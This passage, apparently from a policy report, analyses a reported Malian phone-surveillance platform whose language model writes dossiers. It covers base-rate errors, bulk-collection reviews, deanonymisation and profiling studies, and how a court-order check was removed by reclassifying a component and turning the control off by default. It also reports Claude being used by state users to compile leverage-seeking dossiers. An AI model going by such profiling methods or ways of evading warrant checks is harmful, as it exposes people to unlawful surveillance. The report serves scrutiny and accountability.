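All of these errors are worse when targets are rare. The figures in this example are illustrative, not measurements of Lakana 360's performance. Suppose that 1,000 of Mali's 25 million SIMs belong to real targets, and that a test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. That is far more accurate than one could expect from a guess about secret meetings.

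| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 249,990 | 24,749,010 | 24,999,000 |
| Total | 250,980 | 24,749,020 | 25,000,000 |

The test flags about 251,000 SIMs, of which 990, or roughly one in 250, belong to real targets. False flags far outnumber correct ones because there are 25,000 times as many other people as targets. For even half of the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one person in 25,000.

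Running a second test on the flagged people can help. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it leaves about 980 targets and 2,500 other people, so 28% of the remaining flags are correct. In practice, different tests often make the same mistakes. A travelling trader, for example, calls many people, appears in unusual places and changes SIMs to get cheaper rates, and so could trigger several alerts.

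Starting with a smaller group helps more. If police have reason to think that 100 of 10,000 phones belong to an armed network, the original test finds 99 of them and wrongly flags 99 others. This is why phone records work better for following up a lead than for screening a population. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* makes the related argument that inherent performance limits reduce what machine learning adds to security when it is used for mass surveillance. This objection does not apply when an officer already has a suspect's number and wants to know whom the suspect calls.

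### Has bulk collection worked elsewhere?

The best-documented case is the NSA's collection of nearly all the call records of certain US telephone companies, which began after the attacks of September 2001. The records did not include what callers said. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined it with access to classified material. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board's chairman told Congress that it had not found "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not involved in planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

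The board also reviewed twelve cases that the intelligence agencies had presented as successes. One was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered the plotter through emails to an al-Qaeda courier, and the phone records only supported what investigators already knew about an accomplice. In most of the cases, the records duplicated information that the FBI had obtained in other ways. They had some use in showing that a foreign suspect had no contacts in the United States, which spared investigators chasing false leads.

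Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed ending the programme. Medine reports that Brand argued its value might not become clear until the next large plot, when a quick search across several companies' records "could be critical". Cook valued it as a way to decide which leads deserved attention and to check intelligence from other sources. Brand was in effect describing insurance, which can be worth having even in years without a claim, but this also means that years without a result can't count against her argument. The majority held that the government had to show a real gain in security to justify keeping everyone's records.

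A narrower programme replaced it in 2015, which gave the NSA records only for approved targets and their contacts. By 2019 it had produced 15 intelligence reports. According to the PCLOB, which partly blamed changes in technology, the FBI found most of them redundant. Only two gave the FBI new information. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*, writes that one led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, while the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

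In Britain, David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He called bulk phone data "crucial" for counterterrorism and counter-espionage, and thought it had almost certainly saved lives. MI5, the domestic security service, gave his review team 25 case studies, and the team questioned staff and read internal documents. In seven cases, MI5 had used the data to identify somebody. Three of these involved a real terrorist threat and two involved espionage. In another, the person behind a threat turned out to be a known hoaxer, so MI5 could drop the matter quickly.

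The civil liberties group Liberty objected that targeted requests to phone companies would have produced some of the same results. Anderson replied that such requests would have been too slow in some cases, and that in others MI5 did not know enough to make them. Searching a single database was much faster than querying each company separately, which mattered after the failed car bombs in London and the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007. The review's evidence is limited, however, because the agencies chose the cases and MI5 said it was difficult or impossible to work out what the alternatives would have cost. The government also did not ask Anderson whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

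The disagreement may come partly from how the two countries used their data. The NSA ran searches on fewer than 300 numbers in 2012, while MI5 made 20,042 applications to consult its records in 2015. MI5 used the data as an everyday tool for its own investigations, whereas the NSA passed leads to the FBI, which had other ways of getting the same records. In both countries, though, most successes began with a lead. Neither review provides good evidence that software can find unknown terrorists by screening a whole population for suspicious behaviour.

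ANSE might gain more from phone records than the FBI did, because it probably has fewer other sources, such as bank records and cameras. But it might gain less, because network coverage is thin in parts of the country where armed groups operate. Either way, the American defence of bulk collection does not apply well to Lakana 360. Brand and Cook stressed that the NSA obtained no content or names and that strict rules governed its searches. Anthropic describes a platform that has the content of calls, can look up names in the civil registry, and writes dossiers without requiring a court order.

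### People the platform never flags

A surveillance system can change the behaviour of people it never singles out. The PCLOB expected the NSA programme to have this "chilling effect". Medine explained that people with lawful reasons to keep a contact private must give up the contact, reduce it or go to some expense to hide it. His examples were journalists talking to sources, and campaign groups talking to members, donors and whistleblowers. The board was reasoning about how people would respond and did not measure how many did. It had also seen no sign that the NSA was misusing the records against critics.

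Malians have stronger grounds for caution because journalists and opposition figures have been detained and abducted in documented cases. The effect doesn't depend on how well the platform works. Someone who reads that the state is constantly watching all 25 million SIMs may stop calling a human rights group even if ANSE has connected the software to only one network, or if most of its flags are wrong. Mistaken flags may even strengthen the effect, because obeying the law doesn't protect people if the software often flags the innocent.

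This harm is very hard to measure. A wrongful arrest leaves evidence: a prisoner, a family and perhaps a court file. When a civil servant decides not to call a reporter about a stolen budget, there is no call record, and the reporter never learns about the theft.

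## What does a language model add when it writes the dossiers?

An officer who searches a database of phone records gets a list of calls, times and cells, and has to interpret it. According to Anthropic, Lakana 360 lets the officer enter any phone number and receive a finished dossier from a language model that runs on the customer's own machines. The dossier draws on the same records, but the officer no longer has to read them.

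Anthropic doesn't explain how the dossier component works. In such systems, ordinary software usually looks up the phone number in the databases and passes the results to the model as text, with instructions on what the dossier should cover. The model then writes the dossier by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. It can leave out records, misread them or add details that aren't in them.

### Fewer analysts, more dossiers

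The best evidence on labour comes from a case in China that Anthropic tracks as GTG-14020. Anthropic reports that a religious-affairs intelligence unit that once had "many teams of analysts" had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. One person ran four lines of work at once. The user gave Claude material in several languages and had it fill in Chinese-language templates about Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and some private citizens. Each template covered the target's activities related to China, any scandals, and *zhuāshǒu* ("grab handles"), meaning leverage that officials could use against the person.

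Even 2,000 investigations a month would mean about 90 every working day, or one every five minutes. A small office could skim that many but couldn't check their sources. The figure needs some caution because Anthropic gives it only in its overview of the surveillance cases and doesn't explain where it comes from or how much work counted as an "investigation".

In a second Chinese case, GTG-14022, the model ranked material as well as summarising it. The user told Claude to act as a senior public opinion analyst for the government and gave it 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article by political sensitivity, reworded it according to fixed rules ("Taiwan government" became "Taiwan authorities") and formatted the result as a briefing for officials. Some briefings recommended enforcement actions that only a state could carry out. One person could read 30 articles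 a day without help, so the main benefit of using Claude was probably getting a briefing every day, in the same format and with the same political line, with very little human work.

Anthropic could see the text Claude wrote in both Chinese cases, but it can't see what the local model in Mali writes. The Chinese cases therefore show how much a security service can produce with a capable model, but not that ANSE produces anything similar.

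Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. That fits the Chinese cases, where the targets were groups the state had watched for years. But the time a dossier takes also affects whether a service investigates less important people. A service has to choose its targets if each dossier takes an analyst two days, but if one takes a few minutes, an officer can order a dossier on an opposition leader's driver out of curiosity.

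*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the saving in an experiment. The researchers gave an AI agent (a model that can search the web and act on what it finds) the names and workplaces of 30 consenting computer scientists and had it compile a profile of each from public sources. Human experts doing the same task took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts on average, all correct. The most accurate version of the agent took 21 minutes, with no human labor, and found 96 facts, 93% of them correct. A version built on a different model found 70 facts in five minutes. The researchers put the cost at under $3 per person, so 10,000 profiles would cost less than $30,000.

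At 93% accuracy, each profile contained six or seven false statements, while the experts' profiles contained none. A third version of the agent found about 100 facts but got roughly 21 of them wrong. A reader could find the errors only by checking every fact, which would use up much of the time saved. The researchers chose academics because academics leave an unusually full and orderly public record, so profiles of most other people would probably be thinner.

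### Linking scattered clues

Conventional software can join records in different formats, such as call logs, intercepted calls and registry entries, if they share a phone number or an identity number. A language model can also connect them by meaning, for example by linking "my brother's pharmacy" in a text message to the particular shop it probably refers to.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and links, then asked an AI agent to identify each user. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

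In a larger test, the researchers searched 89,000 forum accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. When they set the system to answer only if it was very confident, so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the matching accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

These users had never tried to hide, which probably made them easier to find. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some of the identifying details. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be correct.

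Rare targets make this kind of search harder, as they do with phone records. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9% of the matches while keeping 90% of its answers correct. That estimate is shaky because it holds only if the system wrongly matches no more than about one in a million of the accounts that have no match, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts.

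Other studies had models infer personal attributes instead of names. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) inferred the age and sex of 208 Reddit users from their comments and was right 85% of the time. It was right 87% of the time on invented users, for whom it inferred eight attributes, including income and birthplace. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared models with 20 computer science students, who tried to infer 12 attributes from the posts and pictures of invented people. The students averaged 36%, and every model did better, though the students were not trained analysts.

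Results are much weaker when the evidence is indirect. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) had a model guess people's characteristics from the adverts they had seen. The model chose the right age band 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common band. It chose the right political party 42% of the time.

None of these experiments used phone records. The text messages and calls that Lakana 360 reportedly collects resemble forum posts, because people talk in them about their work, families and plans. Call detail records, which list only calls and the cells that carried them, are more like the adverts. A model would therefore probably infer much more about someone whose conversations ANSE had captured than about someone for whom ANSE had only these records.

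### A model trained on intercepted calls

The closest known parallel to Lakana 360's dossier writer is an Israeli language model. *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Unit 8200, the army's surveillance agency, had built the model from intercepted Palestinian communications. The article came from a joint investigation by the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. One source in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* put the training material at 100 billion words of Arabic.

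The unit wanted a model that could "answer questions" about individuals. Ori Goshen, whose company, AI21 Labs, had employees working on the project as reservists, said the main attraction for intelligence agencies is finding information scattered across many sources. An officer could ask whether two people had ever met. It was unclear at the time whether the army had started using the model.

The army already used smaller language models to transcribe and translate calls and to pick out Palestinians whose words suggested "troublemaking". Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that these tools, together with mass surveillance, had greatly increased the number of arrests. Commanders who knew no Arabic could now read the translated material and choose suspects without going through the unit's language specialists. One source said that sometimes a commander wanted 100 arrests a month. The sources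 are anonymous, and the army replied only that professionals use such tools in a rigorous process to ensure maximum accuracy. The officer who led the project described it in a public lecture, however, so its existence is well established.

Unit 8200 built its own model partly because existing models could handle standard Arabic but not the dialects people speak on the phone. ANSE may have a similar problem with Bambara, which has far less written text for a model to learn from. Newer models cover more languages, but Anthropic doesn't mention any training on Malian calls. If ANSE is using a ready-made model, its summaries of Bambara conversations may contain translation errors that an officer reading the French text wouldn't notice.

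### How an ambiguous record becomes an accusation

Suppose a motorcycle mechanic in Bamako phones a customer and says, "The parts have come. Come after dark, and avoid the main road." The customer once received a call from a number on a watch list. A model could misread these calls as suspicious and write a false dossier without inventing any of them.

| In the records | In the dossier | What the model added |
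|---|---|---|
| The mechanic says that "the parts" have arrived | "The subject supplies components" | A word that suggests weapons |
| The customer should come after dark and avoid the main road | "and arranges deliveries at night to evade checkpoints" | A motive |
| A watch-listed number once called the customer | "to a member of an armed network" | Membership, from one incoming call |

The mechanic may work in the evening because the days are too hot, and there may be roadworks on the main road. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but one who had listened to the call would know how little evidence there was, and might phone a colleague to ask what the mechanic usually sells. An officer who receives only the finished text sees one fluent sentence in the same official style as a dossier based on years of evidence.

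Instructions can make this worse. In GTG-14020, the templates had a place for scandals and leverage, which makes a model more likely to supply some. The user also told Claude to write from "China's standpoint" and to describe Falun Gong as an "evil cult". Every dossier would then present the state's judgement as a finding about the person.

One dossier can also seem to confirm an error in another. If the platform stores the mechanic's dossier and later uses it to write the customer's, the second dossier may describe the customer as a contact of "a known supplier of components". An officer comparing the two would see that they agree, although both are based on the same phone call. Anthropic says that the dossier component keeps data indefinitely, but does not say whether it reuses old dossiers this way.

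An officer still has to decide what to do with a dossier, but that may be a weak safeguard. +972 Magazine cites its earlier reporting on Lavender, a program that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to its sources, the Israeli army bombed many of them even though it knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time, and human approval served as a "rubber stamp". Lavender classifies people rather than writing dossiers, so the comparison is limited, but it suggests that people under pressure will approve a machine's output even when they know its error rate, and a dossier usually comes without one.

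Replacing analysts with a language model also leaves fewer people who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. More than a decade ago, former Unit 8200 soldiers revealed that they had monitored innocent civilians to find material for blackmail, such as debts, illnesses or sexual orientation. The public learned of this because some of the people who did the work later objected. Human analysts don't guarantee restraint, though. Those soldiers spoke up only after collecting the material, and an analyst in Bamako may not feel free to question anything.

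### How often do models guess?

The mechanic's dossier exaggerates what is in the records. Models also "hallucinate", or produce false statements with no basis at all. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test for this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which a model can decline to answer. Their company, Artificial Analysis, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, defined as wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly.

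Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of Artificial Analysis' test introduced in October 2026.

A rate of 4% means that, of the questions a model doesn't get right, it answers 4% wrongly and declines the rest. If it gets 75 out of 100 questions right, it answers about one of the other 25 wrongly. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines questions it can't answer, which is why the very small model LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, 79%, but isn't among the three models with the lowest rates.

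These figures are of little use for estimating how often ANSE's dossiers are wrong, because AA-Omniscience asks models to recall facts from memory, whereas a dossier writer has the records in front of it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes a Google test that scores recall and the use of supplied documents separately, because a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Having the records should prevent many invented facts, since the model doesn't need to remember whom the mechanic called. But AA-Omniscience doesn't test for the errors in the mechanic's dossier, where the model had the right record and read too much into it. There is also no score to look up for ANSE's model, because nobody outside the project has named it.

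A test that compares finished documents with their sources would be a better guide. Artificial Analysis runs one for legal work and gives a document no credit if it contains a serious hallucination. ANSE could run a similar test on its own system by ordering dossiers on volunteers whose lives it already knew about. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any such testing.

### Could a model be easier to check than an analyst?

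A language model could arguably make the dossiers easier to check. An analyst may not remember, or may not admit, why a particular call seemed suspicious. A computer system can save the records that went into a dossier, the instructions and every draft. An inspector could then remove the mechanic's phone call, run the system again and see whether the accusation disappears, which is impossible with an analyst's memory.

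Khan and colleagues tried something very similar. Their system links each inference about a Reddit user to the posts behind it, usually about 3% of everything the person wrote. When the researchers deleted those posts, the system's accuracy fell much further than when they deleted the same number at random. Two readers who didn't know how the researchers had chosen the posts judged that the cited ones supported the inference 85% of the time.

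The same experiment shows why citations aren't enough. The two readers also thought that randomly chosen posts supported the inference 33% of the time. Some of those posts may have contained real clues, but the result suggests that people who already have the conclusion can find support for it in unrelated posts. A model given only the cited posts inferred the right age or sex in only 52% of cases. The system was also less accurate than a simpler one that just read all the comments, scoring 85% against 95% among users whom every method could handle. A security service might well prefer the more accurate system, even if nobody could check its reasoning.

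Citations can also be false. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tools for lawyers that look up documents before answering. An earlier version of the study, *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, found that looking up documents seemed to help but that hallucinations remained common. In one answer, a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw cited a paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. The tools have changed since then. A lawyer can find a mistake like this by looking up the rules, but the subject of a secret dossier has no chance to check its citations.

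A dossier system would need several features that fluent text doesn't provide by itself to be easier to check than an analyst. The software, not the model, should attach the source records to each sentence, because a model can invent a reference. The system should keep observations separate from inferences, so that "he told a customer to come after dark" isn't merged with "he evades checkpoints". It should also look for evidence against its conclusion, such as the mechanic's 40 other calls about brake pads and tyres. And it should be able to decline to draw a conclusion, as Lermen and colleagues' agent did for about a quarter of the forum users.

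The system would also need a log that staff could not alter, showing who ordered each dossier, why, and which records and model produced it. Someone outside ANSE would have to read the log and have the power to correct a dossier or stop its use. Otherwise the log might help ANSE find its own mistakes, but it would not protect the mechanic.

Anthropic doesn't mention citations or logs in Lakana 360, but its account is short and could easily have left them out. If officers don't need a court order, then even with citations and logs, an inspector could trace every sentence about the mechanic to its source and still not know whether anyone had the right to look him up.

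## How was the court-order requirement removed?

According to Anthropic, the dossier component of Lakana 360 at first required a court order but later did not. If ANSE holds the phone records itself, no mobile operator can insist on seeing an order before an officer searches them. The legal requirement then restrains officers only if the software enforces it or someone checks their searches afterwards.

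### How software can enforce a court order

A programmer can turn a legal rule into conditions that a request must meet before the program runs. This works best when the rule is specific, as Mali's rule on interception is. The country's Code of Criminal Procedure, *Loi n°2024-028 du 13 décembre 2024 portant Code de procédure pénale* (2024), published in the Journal officiel de la République du Mali, requires a written order for interception from an investigating judge (a judge who directs inquiries into serious offences). The order must specify the line, the offence and the duration, each of which can become a field on a form.

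| What the code requires | How software could enforce it |
|---|---|
| A judge's written order | The officer enters the order's number, and the program looks it up in a register kept by the court |
| A particular line | The program releases data only for the phone number in the order |
| An offence carrying at least three years in prison | The officer selects the offence, and the program rejects minor ones |
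| A fixed duration | Access ends on the expiry date |
| A written record of each interception | The program logs the officer, the order, the time and the data released |

If a field is empty or an entry doesn't match the order, the program returns nothing.

Anthropic gives no details of the original check. It may have worked as in the table, or it may have been a single field that accepted any number. Even that kind of field is useful, because an officer who invents an order number leaves a false record that an inspector can check against the court's files.

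Suppose an ANSE officer wants a dossier on the motorcycle mechanic who told a customer to come after dark. On 3 March the officer enters the mechanic's phone number and leaves the court-order field empty. The program refuses the request and logs the attempt. The officer then has to persuade a judge to sign an order, and the only grounds are that the customer once received a call from a number on a watch list. A careful judge would probably want more than that, so the officer might never get the order. If the judge signs an order that expires on 3 June, the officer gets a dossier on the mechanic for the period the order covers. On 4 June the program again refuses requests for the mechanic's number. A dossier on the customer requires a second order.

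### What changed in the dossier component

In a sentence listing four changes, Anthropic reports that the warrant requirement was removed from the component that writes dossiers. The consultant probably requested this. The sentence covers only that component, so other parts of the platform may still require a warrant. That would be a weak protection, because the dossiers draw on the same data. An officer who couldn't open the mechanic's call log without a warrant could request a dossier that summarised it.

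The component was also "reclassified as a national pipeline". In programming, a pipeline is a series of steps that data passes through automatically. Anthropic doesn't explain the phrase, but the component had probably been a tool for individual cases, in which an officer asked about one number under one order. A national pipeline would routinely process numbers from across the country, with no individual case and so no order to ask for. "National pipeline" may instead have been only a label in the settings that determined which rules applied. Either way, the new classification would have taken the component out of the category that needed an order, without anyone having to argue that the legal rule was wrong.

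Third, the control is now off by default. It must therefore still exist in some form, which seems to conflict with the statement that the requirement was removed. Most likely, a compulsory check became optional. ANSE could turn it on, but that would slow down its own officers' work. Keeping the option may also help ANSE's image, because it could truthfully tell a visitor that its platform supports court orders.

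Finally, the component now keeps data indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't say whether this covers only the finished dossiers or also the calls and texts behind them. If it covers both, an officer in 2036 could look up whom the mechanic phoned in 2026, for a purpose nobody has thought of yet. The code requires prosecutors to have recordings of intercepted communications destroyed once the time limit for prosecution has passed, normally seven years for lesser offences and fifteen for the most serious. Terrorist crimes have no time limit, so the state could lawfully keep those recordings forever. But that exception applies to recordings that a judge ordered in a particular investigation, and the mechanic has never been part of one.

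After the four changes, the officer enters the mechanic's number on 3 March and within minutes receives a dossier based on everything the platform holds about that phone. Next, the officer looks up the customer, then the customer's brother. No judge hears about the three searches, and the dossiers stay in the system. Anthropic doesn't say whether the platform keeps a log. If it does, the log may show who searched for whom, but it would not show why, because there is no order and no stated offence.

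### Which Malian law requires an order?

Anthropic says only that a court must approve the release of some surveillance records, so linking this requirement to a particular statute is an inference. The best candidate is Article 932 of the code, which covers terrorism, cybercrime, organised crime and major economic offences. It allows either a specialised prosecutor or an investigating judge to authorise interception. It separately allows the investigating judge to authorise the release of detailed call records, along with the phone's GPS position at the time of each call.

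That sentence fits Anthropic's description well, because it concerns records instead of live calls and mentions only a judge. The fit isn't perfect, because the sentence begins "under the same conditions", which a prosecutor could read as including prosecutors.

| Power | Who can authorise it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Interception in ordinary serious cases | Investigating judge | As stated in the order |
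| Interception in terrorism, cybercrime, organised-crime and major economic cases | Specialised prosecutor or investigating judge | Six months at a time, up to 30 months in the gravest cases |
| Call records and positions in those same cases | Investigating judge | "Under the same conditions" |
| Live location tracking | Usually a prosecutor for the first month, then a judge | Usually one month at a time |

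In October 2024, the National Transition Council, the legislature under military rule, adopted the code that contains these rules. If Anthropic is right that the consultant designed the platform to get around the law, that law is probably one the present government made.

The code also requires a judge to inform the head of the bar before intercepting a lawyer's phone, and the justice minister before intercepting a recognised human rights defender's. It forbids interception that would reveal a journalist's source in breach of the press law. If investigators ignore these rules, the proceedings are void. A platform could enforce the rules with a list of protected numbers, but Anthropic mentions no such list and says the consultant wanted dossiers on "any" phone number.

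Malian law allows software that links records but sets strict limits on it. Police, gendarmes and customs officers can use such programs to compare how crimes were committed, but only with material from case files they already hold. Names stay hidden until the program finds a match. Only individually authorised staff can use the software, and they must erase personal data when the investigation closes, or after three years at most. The Council of Ministers must approve the software by decree. ANSE isn't among the services listed, so these rules probably don't govern Lakana 360 directly.

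The 2019 cybercrime law is a second possible source of the court-order rule. According to the Council of Europe's *Politiques / stratégies en matière de cybercriminalité*, the law provides for computer searches in criminal investigations and for real-time interception. It also requires service providers to have the technical means for interception. If the mobile operators have obeyed the law, their networks already have interception equipment, and Lakana 360 may only have needed a connection to it to get calls.

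Critics have long found the cybercrime law weak on privacy. Toussi, writing for the digital-rights group CIPESA, warned that several provisions threatened privacy and free expression, especially given the state of Mali's democracy. DataGuidance's *Mali* reports that the country's data-protection authority, the APDP, complained in April 2020 that the law had no penalties for privacy violations. Mali has had a general law on personal data since 2013, but Coulibaly (2026), a Malian scholar, finds that the legal framework still has gaps that upset the balance between security and freedom.

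### Do these rules bind ANSE?

The Code of Criminal Procedure, which governs criminal investigations, includes mayors, senior police and gendarmes in its list of judicial police officers, but nobody from ANSE. A separate ordinance of 1 October 2021, printed in the Journal officiel de la République du Mali (2021), established ANSE and charged it with anticipating threats "by all means", including information technology, and monitoring "subversion" at home and abroad.

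The agency's agents can requisition help from any qualified person or organisation, which would include a mobile operator and its engineers. Article 5 gives them access to all public and private institutions and bars anyone from refusing them a document or file, but the article begins with the words "in compliance with the laws in force".

A lawyer for ANSE could argue that the agency gathers intelligence and doesn't investigate crimes, so the code's court-order requirement doesn't apply and Article 5 gives it all the authority it needs. A lawyer for the mechanic could answer that the code is one of the laws in force, and that a right to enter institutions and read their files doesn't include a right to record everyone's calls. The mechanic's lawyer seems to have the better argument on the text, because the ordinance never mentions interception and doesn't expressly exempt ANSE from needing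 a court order. The platform's history also supports this argument, since somebody involved in the project originally thought that the dossier component should require an order. A Malian court would have to settle the question, and a case would be hard to bring because people don't know that they have a dossier.

Supervision is a clearer weakness. The ordinance places ANSE directly under the president, who appoints its director, and names no judge, parliamentary committee or inspector to oversee the agency. Agents are immune from prosecution for acts in the course of their duties, except for serious offences involving negligence or flagrant breaches of procedure. Even then, they can be prosecuted only if ANSE's director hands them over to the courts. A presidential decree sets out how the agency operates and could add internal controls, but the president could also withdraw them.

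Mali adopted a new law on the general organisation of defence and security on 15 July 2026 (Journal officiel de la République du Mali, 2026). The law may have changed ANSE's position, but Anthropic's surveillance cases run from January to July, so the consultant probably did most of the work under the older rules.

### International standards for direct access

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that binds Mali, prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and correspondence. Interference is unlawful if national law doesn't permit it. Interference that national law permits can still be arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. Even if ANSE's lawyer won the argument over the ordinance, the government would still have to explain why compiling a dossier on the mechanic was reasonable. The UN Human Rights Committee, which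 monitors the treaty, has asked Mali what remedies are available to people who say the state has violated their rights under it.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights set more specific standards in its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression. Under it, states should not collect, store or analyse people's communications indiscriminately. Surveillance should be targeted, based on reasonable suspicion, authorised in advance by an independent judge, and limited in time and scope. The state should later notify the person it monitored, and an independent body should review the system. Lakana 360, as Anthropic describes it, would meet almost none of these standards. Because the declaration is a guide to interpreting the African Charter and not a treaty, Malians can cite it in court, but not as binding law.

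The European Court of Human Rights has no authority over Mali, but it has examined a very similar arrangement. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a Russian editor complained that mobile operators had to install equipment giving the security services direct access to phone calls. Russian law required a judge's authorisation, but the services didn't have to show it to the phone company, and technical rules prohibited the equipment from logging interceptions. The court found that a system in which the services never have to show an authorisation to anyone is "particularly prone to abuse", and that without logs, supervisors couldn't discover interceptions that no judge had approved. It ruled that Russia had violated the right to privacy, even though the editor couldn't prove that anyone had listened to his calls.

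*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) is more favourable to governments. The court accepted that a state can intercept communications in bulk to look for threats if safeguards apply at every stage. An authority independent of the government must approve the operation at the start, and another independent body must be able to review it afterwards. Britain lost partly because a minister had approved its warrants, and partly because analysts could search for identifiable people without first getting separate approval inside the agency.

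The African Commission and the European court therefore disagree on whether mass collection can ever be acceptable. This disagreement would matter a great deal for Lakana 360's collection layer, but it matters much less for the dossier component, because the mechanic's phone number is a search term tied to an identifiable person and even the European standard requires someone to approve such a search first. The British case also mainly concerned international communications, whereas Lakana 360 reportedly monitors Mali's own population.

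### The FBI's uncounted searches

Courts and auditors do not guarantee that an agency will follow its rules. The FBI searches data collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which let US agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Americans who communicate with those foreigners end up in the data too, so Congress tightened the rules in 2024. The requirements for searching for an American include a written justification and advance approval from an FBI lawyer, according to *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies.

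According to the fact sheet, these reforms are "fully implemented". But the FBI had an "advanced filter function", which Just Security describes as a way to retrieve the communications of particular foreign targets. An agent could open a foreigner's messages and narrow them to those exchanged with one American. This gave much the same result as searching for the American directly, yet the FBI did not record a reason, get approval or count the search. The agents may have regarded filtering as different from searching. Lakana 360's dossiers could create the same kind of gap if the platform's other components still require a court order.

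Justice Department lawyers who oversee the FBI learned of the tool in August 2024. The matter went to the special court that supervises this surveillance, whose March 2025 opinion revealed the violations, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. Congress had also ordered an outside check, which led to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025).

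However, nobody could reconstruct the missing records. Goitein (2026) told the US Senate in January that it was still unknown how many searches for Americans had been made with the tool and what share of them broke the rules. In March, ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gave a compliance rate of 98.9%, but that rate covers only the searches that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed.

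The problem also came back. A classified court opinion of 17 March 2026 found compliance problems with "filtering tools", according to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026). The American Prospect (2026) reports that the court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools. In October, Laperruque argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) that the government was breaking the law by keeping the opinion secret. The privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain it. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but surveillance can continue for up to a year under the authorisation the court gave in March.

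Mali has partial equivalents to these checks for its police. Under the code, prosecutors have direct access to police databases and to the software that links records, and a specially appointed magistrate can inspect both. Under the ordinance on ANSE, no outside lawyer has a right to examine the agency's searches, and no court receives reports about them. The public learned that the warrant check had been removed only because the consultant had used a foreign company's AI to program the platform. Anthropic presumably could no longer see the project after it banned the account.

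### Do emergencies justify access without an order?

The Malian government could reply that it is fighting an insurgency and can't wait for judges. If an armed group kidnaps a bus driver whose phone is still on, ANSE needs the phone's location within minutes, but the nearest investigating judge may be a day's drive away. The driver could be killed before ANSE gets an order.

Article 441 of the Malian code already allows a police officer to start tracking a phone without prior approval if evidence is about to disappear or if people or property are in serious danger. The officer must immediately inform a prosecutor or judge, who can stop the tracking. If the operation involves entering a home, the officer needs a judge's agreement first, and the tracking ends unless the judge confirms it in writing within 24 hours.

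Software could work the same way. An officer would mark the request as an emergency, enter a reason and get access for one day, and the software would alert a magistrate. If the magistrate didn't confirm the request, access would end.

Such an exception needs its own limits. Russia allowed 48 hours of interception without a judge's approval in urgent cases, and the court in *Zakharov* found the safeguards inadequate. The law didn't confine the procedure to serious and immediate dangers. A judge could refuse to extend the interception but couldn't rule on whether it had been justified or order the services to destroy what they had recorded.

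An insurgency is a harder case than a kidnapping, though, because it lasts for years and produces thousands of weak leads, few of which would satisfy a judge. Intelligence officers may need to check a number just to rule it out, and they may fear that someone in the courthouse will warn the suspect. These are real reasons to let ANSE make some searches without a prior order, but they don't justify letting it search without recording why. Even Britain's MI5, which used bulk phone data as an everyday tool, required its staff to apply for access to it.

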